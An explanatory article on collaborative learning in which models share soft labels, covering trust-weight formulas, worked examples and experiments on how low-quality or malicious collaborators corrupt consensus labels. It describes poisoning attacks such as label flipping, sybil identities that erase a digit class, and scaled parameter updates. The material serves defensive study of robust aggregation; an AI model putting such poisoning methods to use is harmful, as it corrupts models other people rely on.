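# Protecting collaborative learners from bad collaborators: trust weights and the robustness of consensus labels

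## How models learn from each other's labels, and how one can harm the rest

In collaborative learning, several owners, each with a machine learning model and a private set of labelled examples, improve their models together without sharing the examples. For example, hospitals that photograph skin lesions have diagnosed images they are not allowed to share, but each could benefit from what the others' models have learned. In one branch of the field, the models exchange only labels. Every model labels a pool of unlabelled examples that all participants can see, the participants combine the labels, and every model then trains on the combined labels.

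A *collaborator* is one model, with its owner and its own labelled data, that takes part in such a group (papers also say agent, client, node or worker). The *shared set* is the common pool of examples. A *soft label* is a model's answer for one example, given as class probabilities that sum to one, such as 70% mole, 20% melanoma and 10% wart. A *pseudo-label* is the combined soft label that collaborators train on in place of a true label. Nobody in the group knows the true labels of the shared set, so when a collaborator with a poor model or bad intentions contributes to the pseudo-labels, the others cannot check its answers against the true ones.

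### Federated learning and distillation

The method combines two older ideas. The first is *federated learning*, in which data stay with their owners and only model parameters or predictions are shared. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to a 2016 paper by McMahan and colleagues, who had phones and similar devices in mind. By 2019 Google and Apple were using it for their phone keyboards, and researchers had proposed it for groups of organisations, typically 2 to 100, in fields such as medical imaging and drug discovery. In the usual algorithm, every collaborator trains a copy of the same model, and a server averages the parameters.

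*Distillation* means training one model on the predictions of others. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and explained why soft labels are useful. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it assigns "carrot". These ratios describe how the classes resemble one another, which the label "BMW" alone does not. On handwritten digits, a small network trained on ordinary labels made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it also had to match the soft labels of a large network, which itself made 67.

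In the same work, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single parameter, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Soft labels can evidently teach a collaborator with patchy data about a class for which it has no examples, and presumably they can mislead it about that class just as well.

Distillation also works on unlabelled examples, so it suits a group whose labelled data must stay private. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, federated distillation. Collaborators train on their own data, send their predictions on the shared set to a server, and then train on the combined soft labels it returns. In a more recent scheme, *FedEMA-Distill* (Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir, 2026), devices upload only compressed logits, the raw class scores that a model turns into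 probabilities, and the server distils them into a global model.

### One round of training

*Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, 2023) works without a server. Each collaborator sends its predictions directly to all the others and forms its own pseudo-labels from the predictions it receives.

1. Every collaborator runs its current model over the shared set and broadcasts the resulting soft labels.
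2. Collaborator *i* gives each collaborator *j*, itself included, a *trust weight* wᵢⱼ, which in this method depends on how closely *j*'s predictions resemble *i*'s own. The weights that *i* gives are positive and sum to one.
3. Collaborator *i* forms its pseudo-label for each shared example as the weighted average ψᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ŷⱼ, where ŷⱼ is the soft label from *j*.
4. Collaborator *i* trains its model to minimise the sum *loss on its own labelled examples + λ × disagreement with ψᵢ on the shared set*.

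The *trust matrix* is the table of all trust weights, with one row for each collaborator that gives trust. It need not be symmetric. For example, a hospital with few images may give a high weight to a larger hospital that gives it a low weight in return.

For classification, Fan and colleagues measure disagreement by cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the model's own prediction equals the pseudo-label. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Each collaborator learns alone when λ is zero, and the group's pseudo-labels outweigh the collaborator's own labels when it is very high. Fan and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first five rounds, because an untrained model's predictions are of little use in deciding whom to trust, and at 0.5 from then on. Most of their experiments ran for 50 rounds. As the rounds repeat, the group reaches *consensus* under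 certain conditions, meaning that all collaborators predict the same soft labels on the shared set.

A small case shows how a bad collaborator affects step 3. Three collaborators label a shared example that belongs to the first of three classes. Two sound collaborators predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), while the bad one is certain of the wrong class and predicts (0, 0, 1). If all three have equal weight, the pseudo-label is the average of their predictions, (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Without the bad collaborator, it would be (0.75, 0.15, 0.1). Class one still has the highest probability, but its lead over the runner-up has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.1.

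### How a bad label spreads

A model that trains on a bad pseudo-label passes the error on, because its predictions go into the next round's pseudo-labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two sound models fit their pseudo-label exactly and that their own data does nothing to correct them. After one round, both predict (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the bad collaborator has also trained on the pseudo-label, it predicts the same, and the group stays there, with all three models giving a wrong class 40% probability. If the bad collaborator instead sends (0, 0, 1) again, the new average is about (0.33, 0.07, 0.6). The wrong class now leads, partly because the two sound models, which began with the right answer, each give it 40%.

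A single model can also harm itself with its own wrong labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that label unlabelled images and then train on those labels. Once a network has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label more confidently in the next pass and becomes harder to correct, which the paper calls confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the naive procedure with 4,000 true labels gave an error of 11.4%. Mixup, which makes the network less confident by training it on blends of two images and of their labels, cut the error to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, mixup was no longer enough, and the error was 32.1%. In that case, a training batch of 100 images contains on average one with a true label. The paper's remedy was to include a minimum number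 of truly labelled images in every batch, so that the network was corrected regularly.

In a group, the first term of the loss in step 4 does this correcting. Fan and colleagues base part of their argument for robustness on this term. They argue that a harmful consensus would contradict the honest collaborators' own labels, so with a sensible λ the collaborators may fail to agree at all, which is less harmful than agreeing on bad labels. This holds where a collaborator has its own labels to set against the group's. But in a toy regression problem in the same work, Fan and colleagues observed that where a collaborator has little data of its own, its model fits the pseudo-labels. Its own labels therefore protect it least in the regions where it has the most to gain from collaboration.

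### Kinds of bad collaborator

How much damage a bad collaborator can do depends partly on whether it follows the protocol by training as agreed and sending its model's real predictions. A *low-quality collaborator* follows the protocol but has bad data or a weak model. A *malicious collaborator*, called Byzantine in the literature, may send arbitrary predictions and may coordinate with others. Some of the usual test cases do not fit neatly into either category.

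| Kind | What it does | Does it follow the protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Sends sincere predictions from a model too simple for the task | Yes |
| Wrong training labels | Trains as agreed, on labels that are wrong | Yes, even if someone corrupted the labels on purpose |
| Stubborn | Sends the same predictions every round, whatever the others say | No: it never learns from the pseudo-labels |
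| Colluding | Coordinates its predictions with other bad collaborators | No |
| Many false identities | Joins under several names, each with its own weight | No, even if every copy trains as agreed |
| Wrong on one class only | Predicts well except on a single class | Yes if its data lack that class; no if it lies about it |

Fan and colleagues designed their method for collaborators that communicate honestly, and tested it on weak models and wrong labels. In one experiment, half of the collaborators used a one-layer linear model instead of a deep network. In another, two of ten had trained on completely flipped labels. Label flipping is also a standard attack, since an attacker can corrupt its own training data and then follow every later step correctly. The other collaborators see the same predictions whether the labels were flipped by accident or on purpose, so a defence has to work without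 knowing the motive.

The idea of a stubborn collaborator comes from the study of opinion in social networks, where people repeatedly average their views with those of their neighbours. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) defines a stubborn agent as one whose opinion stays the same whatever the others think. A collaborator would be stubborn, without any cunning, if its software had stopped updating its model. One such member can be enough to bring everyone to its view. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves this under weaker conditions than earlier proofs needed.

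Colluders are the most capable attackers in the table. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) considers attackers who can see every honest prediction before sending their own, plan together, and send any list of probabilities. But they make up less than half of the group, and each keeps the same identity from round to round.

An attacker can use false identities, which security researchers call sybils, to undermine the assumption that attackers are a minority. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that sybils directly increase an attacker's weight in federated learning, because the usual rules count participants or the amount of data they declare. In the three-collaborator example, one extra copy of the bad member moves the plain average to (0.375, 0.075, 0.55), and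 the wrong class wins in the first round. Checking for exact duplicate messages will not reliably expose the copies, since their owner can vary each one slightly.

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) used false identities to attack one class of a shared digit classifier. Ten honest collaborators, each holding the images of one digit, trained the classifier by exchanging parameter updates. The attacker's false identities held images of the digit 1 labeled as 7.

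| Number of false identities | Accuracy on the digit 1 | Share of 1s read as 7 | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Two false identities among twelve participants wiped out the class of 1s, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The set-up favours the attacker, since a single honest collaborator held all the true 1s and two opponents could outvote it, but this is common in groups whose members have different data. The problem can also arise without an attacker. Kovalchuk and colleagues study honest collaborators whose training data lack some of the classes in the shared set. Such a model must still assign probabilities to an example from a class it has never seen, and plain averaging counts its guess as much as an informed answer. A trust weight of the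 kind in step 2 is one number for the whole shared set, so it cannot keep such a collaborator's good answers and drop its bad ones.

### What a defence should achieve

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, name two goals for a defence. *Robustness* means that the model is as accurate under attack as ordinary averaging would make it with no attack. *Fidelity* means that the defence does not reduce accuracy when there is no attack. For attacks on chosen examples, they add that the model should be unlikely to give the answers the attacker wants, which average accuracy alone would not test. They wrote for groups that exchange parameters, but both goals also apply to pseudo-labels. In the running example, a robust defence would bring the label back from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) to near (0.75, 0.15, 0.1).

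The two goals pull against each other, and a bound from Kovalchuk and colleagues shows why. They prove that the expected squared error of a pseudo-label is at most

B² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)χ),

where B limits the systematic error of the weighted mixture, σ² the variance of each collaborator's error, ρ the correlation between collaborators' errors, and χ is the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights make χ as small as it can be: 0.1 for ten collaborators. If a collaborator keeps half the weight for itself and divides the rest evenly, χ rises to about 0.28, and with uncorrelated errors the variance part of the bound nearly triples. When all ten are equally good, that is pure loss, because independent mistakes cancel best in a plain average. Unequal weights pay only when they cut the systematic error B by more than they add in variance, which requires that they fall on the right collaborators.

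Fan and colleagues tested collaborative learning on CIFAR-10, measuring accuracy on the shared set against true labels that the collaborators never saw. With ten honest collaborators and sound data, models averaged 47.5% when trained alone, 61.8% with plain averaging and 61.2% with trust weights that the collaborators recomputed every round. When two of the ten had flipped labels, the other eight averaged 47.0% alone, 59.6% with plain averaging and 60.8% with trust weights. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, trust weights lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in the honest group and raised it by 2.1 in the group with flipped labels, compared with plain averaging. These are means of three runs, and gaps of a point or less could be noise. Learning together made a much larger difference, adding more than 12 points on CIFAR-10 even when the plain average included the two bad members, so a defence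 that made collaborators distrust everyone would have harmed them more than the flipped labels did.

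## Choosing what to share: predictions or model parameters

A group can limit the damage from a bad collaborator before it sets any trust weights, by choosing what collaborators exchange. The main alternative to exchanging soft labels is exchanging model parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, often millions of them.

A parameter can take any value, so a single malicious collaborator can move an average of parameters to any value. Suppose twenty collaborators average one parameter and the nineteen honest ones all send 0.5. A malicious collaborator that wants an average of −3 sends −69.5, because (9.5 − 69.5)/20 = −3. Roux and colleagues describe the same attack on a whole network, in which the attacker multiplies the parameters it wants by the number of collaborators and subtracts everyone else's. The attacker must know the others' parameters to hit an exact target,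 but any sufficiently large numbers will wreck the model.

Soft labels give a bad collaborator much less influence than parameters do. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so with equal weights one collaborator among twenty can shift the average probability of a class by at most 0.05. The Euclidean distance between two soft labels is at most √2 (about 1.41), which occurs when each gives probability 1 to a different class, as in (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Bad labels also change a model only through training, whereas averaged parameters replace the model directly.

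*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) made an early case for sharing predictions instead of parameters, partly because attacks are easier to hide in parameters. Small changes to very many parameters can ruin a network even though each change looks normal, while a label in a ten-class task has only ten numbers. The difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because a collaborator sends a label for every shared example, and 90,000 images with ten classes make 900,000 numbers, though each label is still limited to ten.

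### The bound on the gradient

Roux and colleagues use this limit to prove a theorem about training. In their version, a server averages the collaborators' predictions and trains its own model on the result. At each step it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change to the parameters. The theorem bounds how far malicious labels can move that gradient from what it would have been with honest labels alone.

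Let α be the malicious fraction of the group. For one shared example, let Y_H be the average label from the honest collaborators and Y_B the average from the malicious ones. The server trains on the mixture

Y = (1 − α)Y_H + αY_B,

which differs from the honest average by Y − Y_H = α(Y_B − Y_H).

With cross-entropy or squared error, the gradient for one example has the form Jᵀ(h − y), where h is the model's current prediction and y the label. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each output of the model responds to each parameter (for cross-entropy, the outputs in question are the logits). The server's actual gradient is Jᵀ(h − Y), and the honest one is Jᵀ(h − Y_H). Subtracting one from the other removes h and leaves αJᵀ(Y_H − Y_B). If C is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, then

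size of the gradient error ≤ Cα‖Y_H − Y_B‖ ≤ √2·Cα.

The error therefore grows at most in proportion to the malicious fraction. It is at most about 0.14C when 10% of the group is malicious and 0.64C when 45% is.

The constant C depends on the network, its current parameters and the shared examples, so it can change at every training step, and Roux and colleagues give no value for it. The same argument also limits the size of the honest gradient to at most √2·C. With α at 0.45, the bound therefore permits an error almost half that large. Late in training, when the model nearly fits the honest labels and the honest gradient is small, an error of that size could easily exceed it.

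The theorem is also about stationary points, where the gradient is zero and training stops. If training on the mixed labels reaches such a point, the gradient of the honest objective there is at most √2·Cα. The honest loss is then nearly flat but can still be high, and the theorem gives no figure for accuracy. The theorem also takes the honest labels Y_H as given, although bad labels can make them worse from one round to the next.

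### Noise in the parameters, random labels in the predictions

Roux and colleagues compared sharing predictions with sharing parameters on CINIC-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Twenty collaborators received equal random shares of the training images and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, over ten rounds. In each round, the server sent out its parameters and the collaborators trained on their own images. They then returned either their new parameters, which the server averaged, or their predictions on 90,000 shared images, which the server used for training.

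Parameter averaging collapsed when two of the twenty collaborators sent random noise instead of their parameters. When collaborators shared predictions instead, the malicious ones picked a random class for each image and all reported it with complete certainty. With nine of the twenty doing this, the final model was still 76.9% accurate, compared with 80.2% when everyone was honest.

These are different attacks, and neither system had a defence. A server that checked the size of incoming parameters might have caught the noise. Random labels are a weak attack on predictions, probably because the wrong class changes from image to image and leaves the model no pattern to learn. When the nine malicious members chose their wrong classes more deliberately, accuracy fell to 54.6% under one attack and 45.9% under another. The experiment therefore does not show that prediction sharing tolerates 45%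 malicious members.

Attackers have more options when the group shares parameters than when it shares predictions. Roux and colleagues point out that an attacker can always turn false labels into a false parameter update by training on them. The attacker can therefore use any attack on predictions in a parameter-sharing group, and can also send numbers that no training would produce. Chang and colleagues found parameter sharing vulnerable in separate experiments on four datasets, where one malicious participant alongside 16 to 32 honest ones reduced the accuracy of plain parameter averaging nearly to that of random guessing.

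Sharing predictions may have worked better because the server trained a new model from scratch in every round. Without this restart, poor labels from the early rounds did lasting damage, even when there was no attacker. Collaborators that keep training the same model from round to round do not get this protection.

### How much bad weight changes the winning class

A bounded label can still be wrong. Suppose the honest average favours its top class over the runner-up by a *margin* m, and that malicious collaborators hold a share β of the total weight. Their best move is to put all their probability on the runner-up. The top class keeps (1 − β) times its honest probability. The runner-up also keeps (1 − β) times its own, but gains β. The top class's lead becomes

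(1 − β)m − β,

which is negative, so that the runner-up wins, when β is greater than m/(1 + m).

| Honest margin m | Bad weight needed to change the winner | Malicious collaborators needed in an equally weighted group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 9% | 2 |
| 0.2 | more than 17% | 4 |
| 0.4 | more than 29% | 6 |
| 0.6 | more than 37.5% | 8 |
| 0.8 | more than 44% | 9 |

In the three-collaborator example, the honest margin was 0.6, and the bad collaborator had a third of the weight, less than the 37.5% needed to change the winner. Its vote for the third class cut the winner's lead to 0.1, whereas a vote for the second class would have cut it to 0.07.

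If weights are unequal, β is the sum of the trust weights that a collaborator gives to malicious members, so the threshold can differ between collaborators. Trust weighting is meant to lower β. The examples that need the lowest β are those on which the honest models are uncertain, and presumably a collaborator most wants help with these.

In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) tested how malicious votes for the runner-up class affect a group of 17 models, each trained on a different mix of CIFAR-10 images. A server classified test images by averaging the models' predictions, with no further training. Four of the 17 models were malicious, which gave them enough weight to overturn any honest margin below about 0.31. Plain averaging was 58.7% accurate when they voted for the group's least probable class, and 42.7% accurate when they voted for the most probable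 wrong class.

Disagreement among honest collaborators can make an attack easier. If half are certain of one class and half of another, the margin is zero and any weight on a malicious model decides the label. With more uneven data in the same experiment, accuracy under the two attacks fell to 49.0% and 29.8%. Some of that drop must come from weaker honest models, since each had seen a narrower range of images. But under a milder attack, in which the malicious models inverted their own predictions, the drop was only 5 points, from 65.4% to 60.4%, compared with 13 points when they voted for the strongest wrong class.

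Small margins also limit what a defence can guarantee. Many robust aggregation rules guarantee a result close to the honest average, but Dhasade and colleagues show that a close result can still give the wrong class. If the honest average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the rule returns (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the two are only 0.014 apart, but their top classes differ. The guarantee ensures the same class as the honest average only when the margin is large enough.

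### The need for a suitable shared set

Unlike collaborators that exchange parameters, those that exchange predictions need a shared set of examples, which has to resemble their task. Roux and colleagues assume that the shared examples come from the same distribution as the private ones, and Kovalchuk and colleagues assume that the shared set includes every class.

Such a set can be hard to find even for a standard benchmark. For CIFAR-10, Roux and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled images from another public collection, STL-10. For CIFAR-100, they tried a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then an extended CIFAR-100 set of 30,000 images. Neither gave good accuracy, probably because the images differed too much from the private ones. They then used the CIFAR-100 training images as both the private data and the shared set, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.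 This was good enough for comparing attacks, but a group that could share its private data would not need the method. They suggest generating a shared set with another model, but did not test this.

A mismatch does not always do so much harm. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, trained ten collaborators on moderately uneven shares of CIFAR-10. Under DS-FL, one of the federated distillation schemes tested, accuracy rose from 46.1% alone to 68.5% together when the shared images also came from CIFAR-10. When the shared images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, accuracy still rose from 45.5% to 65.9%. One likely reason is that these collaborators kept training on their own labelled images, whereas the server of Roux and colleagues learned only from the shared set. Ten broad classes are also easier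 to convey through unfamiliar images than a hundred narrow ones.

Even with a suitable shared set, predictions may carry less information than parameters. Chang and colleagues compared the two with 16 honest collaborators on CIFAR-10. Models trained alone averaged 66.8% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for the researchers' prediction-sharing system and 88.4% for parameter averaging. A single model trained on everyone's data reached 90.2%. The prediction-sharing system also used a robust aggregation rule that discards some predictions, so the 8.3-point gap between it and parameter averaging is not due only to sharing predictions. Still, an honest group would have done better with parameters, provided that all its members could use the same network.

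### What predictions reveal about private data

Predictions also leak some private information. Shi and colleagues studied a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about the collaborators' data. It can estimate how many examples of each class a collaborator holds by averaging that collaborator's predictions over a balanced shared set, because a network gives higher probabilities to the classes that were most common in its training data. A network trained on too many cats and trucks, for example, gave photographs of horses an average probability of 22% for "cat" and 7% for "truck".

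The server can also test whether a particular example was in a collaborator's training data. It adds the example to the shared set and checks whether the collaborator is unusually confident about it, compared with models the server has distilled from that collaborator's other predictions. In the CIFAR-10 case where the test worked best, it identified 35.8% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The test works better with a larger shared set. In a case where it was less effective, doubling the set from 5,000 to 10,000 images raised the share of training examples identified from 29.3% to 32.0%. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) also describes a method that reconstructs private training examples from logits.

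Shi and colleagues judge these leaks less severe than those from shared parameters, but reducing them makes the models much less accurate. They tried adding noise during training so that no single example could affect the model much. The smallest amount of noise they tried cut the share of training examples identified from 15.8% to 2.9%, but also cut average accuracy from 59.1% to 48.7%. A collaborator that protects its data this way sends worse labels, which gives the others a reason to trust it less. A group that uses trust weights also can't publish only the average prediction, because each collaborator needs the others' separate predictions to decide whom to trust.

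## Setting trust by agreement with one's own predictions

Since nobody has true labels for the shared set, Fan and colleagues have each collaborator give more trust to those whose predictions are closer to its own. The main alternative is to test the others on labelled examples, as *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does, but each collaborator must then hold back some of its labelled data from training.

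### The trust formula

For each shared example x, collaborator *i* compares its own soft label ŷᵢ with the soft label ŷⱼ from collaborator *j* by *cosine similarity*:

cos(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) = (ŷᵢ · ŷⱼ) / (‖ŷᵢ‖ ‖ŷⱼ‖).

The numerator multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists of probabilities, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 for identical soft labels and 0 when no class has a positive probability in both.

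Collaborator *i* then averages the similarities over the n shared examples, counting each example more heavily the more certain its own prediction is:

sᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₓ cos(ŷᵢ(x), ŷⱼ(x)) / H(ŷᵢ(x)).

H is the *entropy* of a soft label, −Σ p ln p over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. Finally, *i* divides each score by the sum of its scores, so that its row of the trust matrix sums to one:

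wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / Σₖ sᵢₖ.

In the running example, the first sound collaborator predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the bad one (0, 0, 1). The first has similarity 1 with itself, 0.988 with the second and 0.136 with the bad one. Dividing these by their sum, 2.124, gives the weights 0.471, 0.465 and 0.064. The first collaborator's pseudo-label is about (0.70, 0.14, 0.16). The right class leads by 0.54, compared with 0.1 under plain averaging and 0.6 without the bad collaborator.

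The same calculation for the other two collaborators completes the trust matrix.

| Who gives the trust | To the first | To the second | To the bad one | Resulting pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.064 | (0.70, 0.14, 0.16) |
| Second | 0.468 | 0.474 | 0.058 | (0.71, 0.14, 0.15) |
| Bad | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.794 | (0.15, 0.03, 0.81) |

The bad collaborator gives itself 79% of its trust. Nothing is more similar to a soft label than itself, so no collaborator ever trusts another more than itself. Fan and colleagues intend this because nobody has labels to prove a collaborator wrong. But it also means an honest collaborator with bad training data gets little help from the group.

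### When agreement indicates accuracy

Agreement can stand in for accuracy because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. Suppose that *i* names the correct class with probability p and *j* with probability q, that their mistakes are independent, and that wrong answers fall evenly on the other C − 1 classes. The two then name the same class with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(C − 1).

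This agreement rate rises with q whenever p is greater than 1/C, meaning the collaborator giving the trust does better than chance. On CIFAR-10, models trained alone were right 47.5% of the time. By this formula, such a model would agree with an equally good one on 25.6% of the images and with one that is always wrong on 5.8%. A model that only guesses would agree with every collaborator 10% of the time, so its agreement rates would give no information about whom to trust. A model that is always wrong would agree least with the best collaborators. This is one more reason for the five rounds of training alone at the start.

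The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. Two collaborators that have never seen a class may well mistake it for the same familiar class, and each then gives the other more trust because they made the same error.

Trust based on similar predictions has also worked for language models. *Personalized Collaborative Fine-Tuning for On-Device Large Language Models* (2024) compares three ways of setting trust among users who train small sets of added parameters on text from Wikipedias in several languages. Trust based on similar parameters gave everyone nearly the same weight. Trust based on similar predictions or on validation performance produced patterns like those of an ideal "oracle" matrix. The weights from similar predictions were also steadier from round to round, which the paper suggests may explain their better results. But a user there presumably gains most from others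 who have text in the same language, so similarity is close to being the goal itself, whereas in a group that labels a shared set it is useful only as a sign of accuracy.

### The confidence factor

The factor 1/H gives more weight to examples on which the truster (the collaborator giving the trust) is certain. With only one example it has no effect, because it multiplies every score in the truster's row by the same number, which the final division cancels. In the case below, which has two examples, the truster's prediction has entropy 0.1 on the first (with three classes, about 98% on one of them) and 1.0 on the second (roughly 55%, 25% and 20%), so the first example counts ten times as much as the second.

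| | Similarity on the first example | Similarity on the second | Weight without the factor | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truster itself | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Good peer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bad peer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The two peers look alike on the second example, where the truster's own prediction is very uncertain. They differ on the first example, and the factor cuts the bad peer's weight nearly in half.

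Fan and colleagues introduced the confidence factor because nobody knows in advance how much influence each collaborator should have on the final consensus. If the group knew these influences, it could use the Metropolis chain, a standard construction from probability theory, to calculate trust weights that produce them. In their example, three collaborators should each have 30% of the influence and a fourth should have 10%. Under the Metropolis chain, each of the three lowers its trust in the fourth from 1/6 to 1/18 and adds the difference to its trust in itself, which rises from 1/3 to 4/9. The confidence factor is meant to shift trust in the same direction when the right influences are unknown.

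The paper is inconsistent about whose confidence counts. The text refers to examples on which the *other* agent is more confident, but the formula and the appendix use the truster's own entropy. The truster's entropy is the safer choice because a collaborator can affect it only by influencing the truster's training. If the formula used the collaborator's entropy, a collaborator could raise its score by sending more certain predictions, and the bad collaborator in the running example, whose prediction has zero entropy, would have an infinite score.

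The appendix proves that the factor lowers an honest truster's trust in a low-quality collaborator, assuming that the collaborator has a smaller share of the total similarity on examples where the truster is confident than on the rest. In the table, that share is 0.2/2.15, or 9%, on the first example and 0.9/2.8, or 32%, on the second. The result follows from the assumption because giving more weight to the examples with the smaller share lowers the overall share. It remains an open question whether trusters do judge better on examples where they are confident.

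The truster's own predictions are a poor guide to which peers to trust when those predictions are confidently wrong. If the truster's 98% on the first example were for the wrong class, and every number in the table stayed the same, the peer with similarity 0.20 might be right and the peer with similarity 0.95 might be repeating the truster's mistake. The factor would then cut the better peer's weight from 0.22 to 0.12. *CRAD* (2026), which proposes weighting collaborators class by class, warns that confidence is a poor proxy for correctness when a model meets data unlike its training data.

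The factor can also let a few examples almost entirely determine the trust weights. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class 99.9% and divides the rest evenly counts about 177 times as much as one that gives it 50%. A network that has memorised its small private dataset will probably make many predictions as confident as the first, some of them wrong.

### The experiments of Fan and colleagues

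Fan and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they set aside 5% of the images as the shared set, with the same number from each class, and divided the rest among ten collaborators so that each had a different mix of classes. Each collaborator trained ResNet20, a small image network, from scratch for 50 rounds, making five passes over its data in each round.

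The third dataset, Fed-ISIC, consists of photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion from six hospitals, and each hospital was one collaborator. Each hospital started from a network already trained on other images, trained it for 20 rounds, and contributed 50 images to the shared set. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common lesions do not dominate the score.

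The researchers ran each experiment with the original training labels and again after completely flipping the labels of randomly chosen collaborators, two of the ten in the CIFAR groups. With *fixed trust*, the collaborators computed the weights once, after training alone for five rounds, and kept them. With *updated trust*, they recomputed the weights every round. The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs, in per cent. For the experiments with flipped labels, the mean includes only the collaborators whose labels were not flipped.

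| Dataset | Training labels | Alone | Plain averaging | Fixed trust | Updated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All sound | 47.5 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Some flipped | 47.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | All sound | 17.8 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Some flipped | 17.1 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Fed-ISIC | All sound | 24.8 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| Fed-ISIC | Some flipped | 21.7 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 |

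With flipped labels, updated trust beat plain averaging on Fed-ISIC as well as on the CIFAR sets, by 2.2 points. A plot of the trust matrix midway through one run showed that the two collaborators with flipped labels received the least total trust, as intended. With sound labels, plain averaging beat both fixed and updated trust on CIFAR-10 but lost to fixed trust on the other two datasets.

Cao and colleagues call a defence robust if the defended group does as well as plain averaging does when no members are bad. Updated trust fell short of that by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on Fed-ISIC. Perhaps no defence could have closed the gap, because the group also lost the useful labels that the bad members would have supplied had they been sound. A run with only the sound collaborators would have settled this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

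Flipped labels also seem to be a mild test. Fan and colleagues compared their method with four that share parameters, none of them designed here as a defence. Flipping labels lowered the score of one of these, FedDyn, by at most 0.3 points on any of the three datasets. With flipped labels, FedDyn scored 30.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly above updated trust. Updated trust led FedDyn by more than two points on CIFAR-10 and Fed-ISIC, but much of that lead was also present without flipped labels.

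The accuracies are measured on the shared set itself, so they show how well the group labelled that set, not how well the models would do on new images. On Fed-ISIC, the shared set has only 300 images, so a gain of 2.2 points would be about seven images if every image counted equally. The researchers chose λ, the weight of the pseudo-labels in training, by checking accuracy against true labels on a sample of CIFAR-10. A group whose shared set has no true labels would have to choose λ some other way.

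Fan and colleagues report that trust weighting consistently beat both plain averaging and training alone when half of the collaborators had a weak linear model instead of bad labels. On CIFAR-100, the five weak collaborators rightly trusted the strong ones more than the strong ones trusted them. But the models did not always reach consensus, because a linear model may be unable to reproduce the labels the strong models agree on.

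A toy regression problem shows the effect of a weak model more directly. Three collaborators fitted flexible curves to noisy points from a cubic function, each using points from a different region. A fourth could fit only a straight line. With equal weights, the straight line pulled the other three away from the right curve even in regions where they could have fitted it well. With updated trust, the three agreed with one another and predicted well across their combined regions. The fourth still fitted badly after 50 rounds because a straight line cannot match a cubic curve.

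### Fixed or updated trust

Fixed trust weights depend on a judgement that collaborators make early, when their models are still poor. Collaborators can revise that judgement by updating the weights during training, but each round of training on pseudo-labels makes the predictions of good and bad collaborators more alike.

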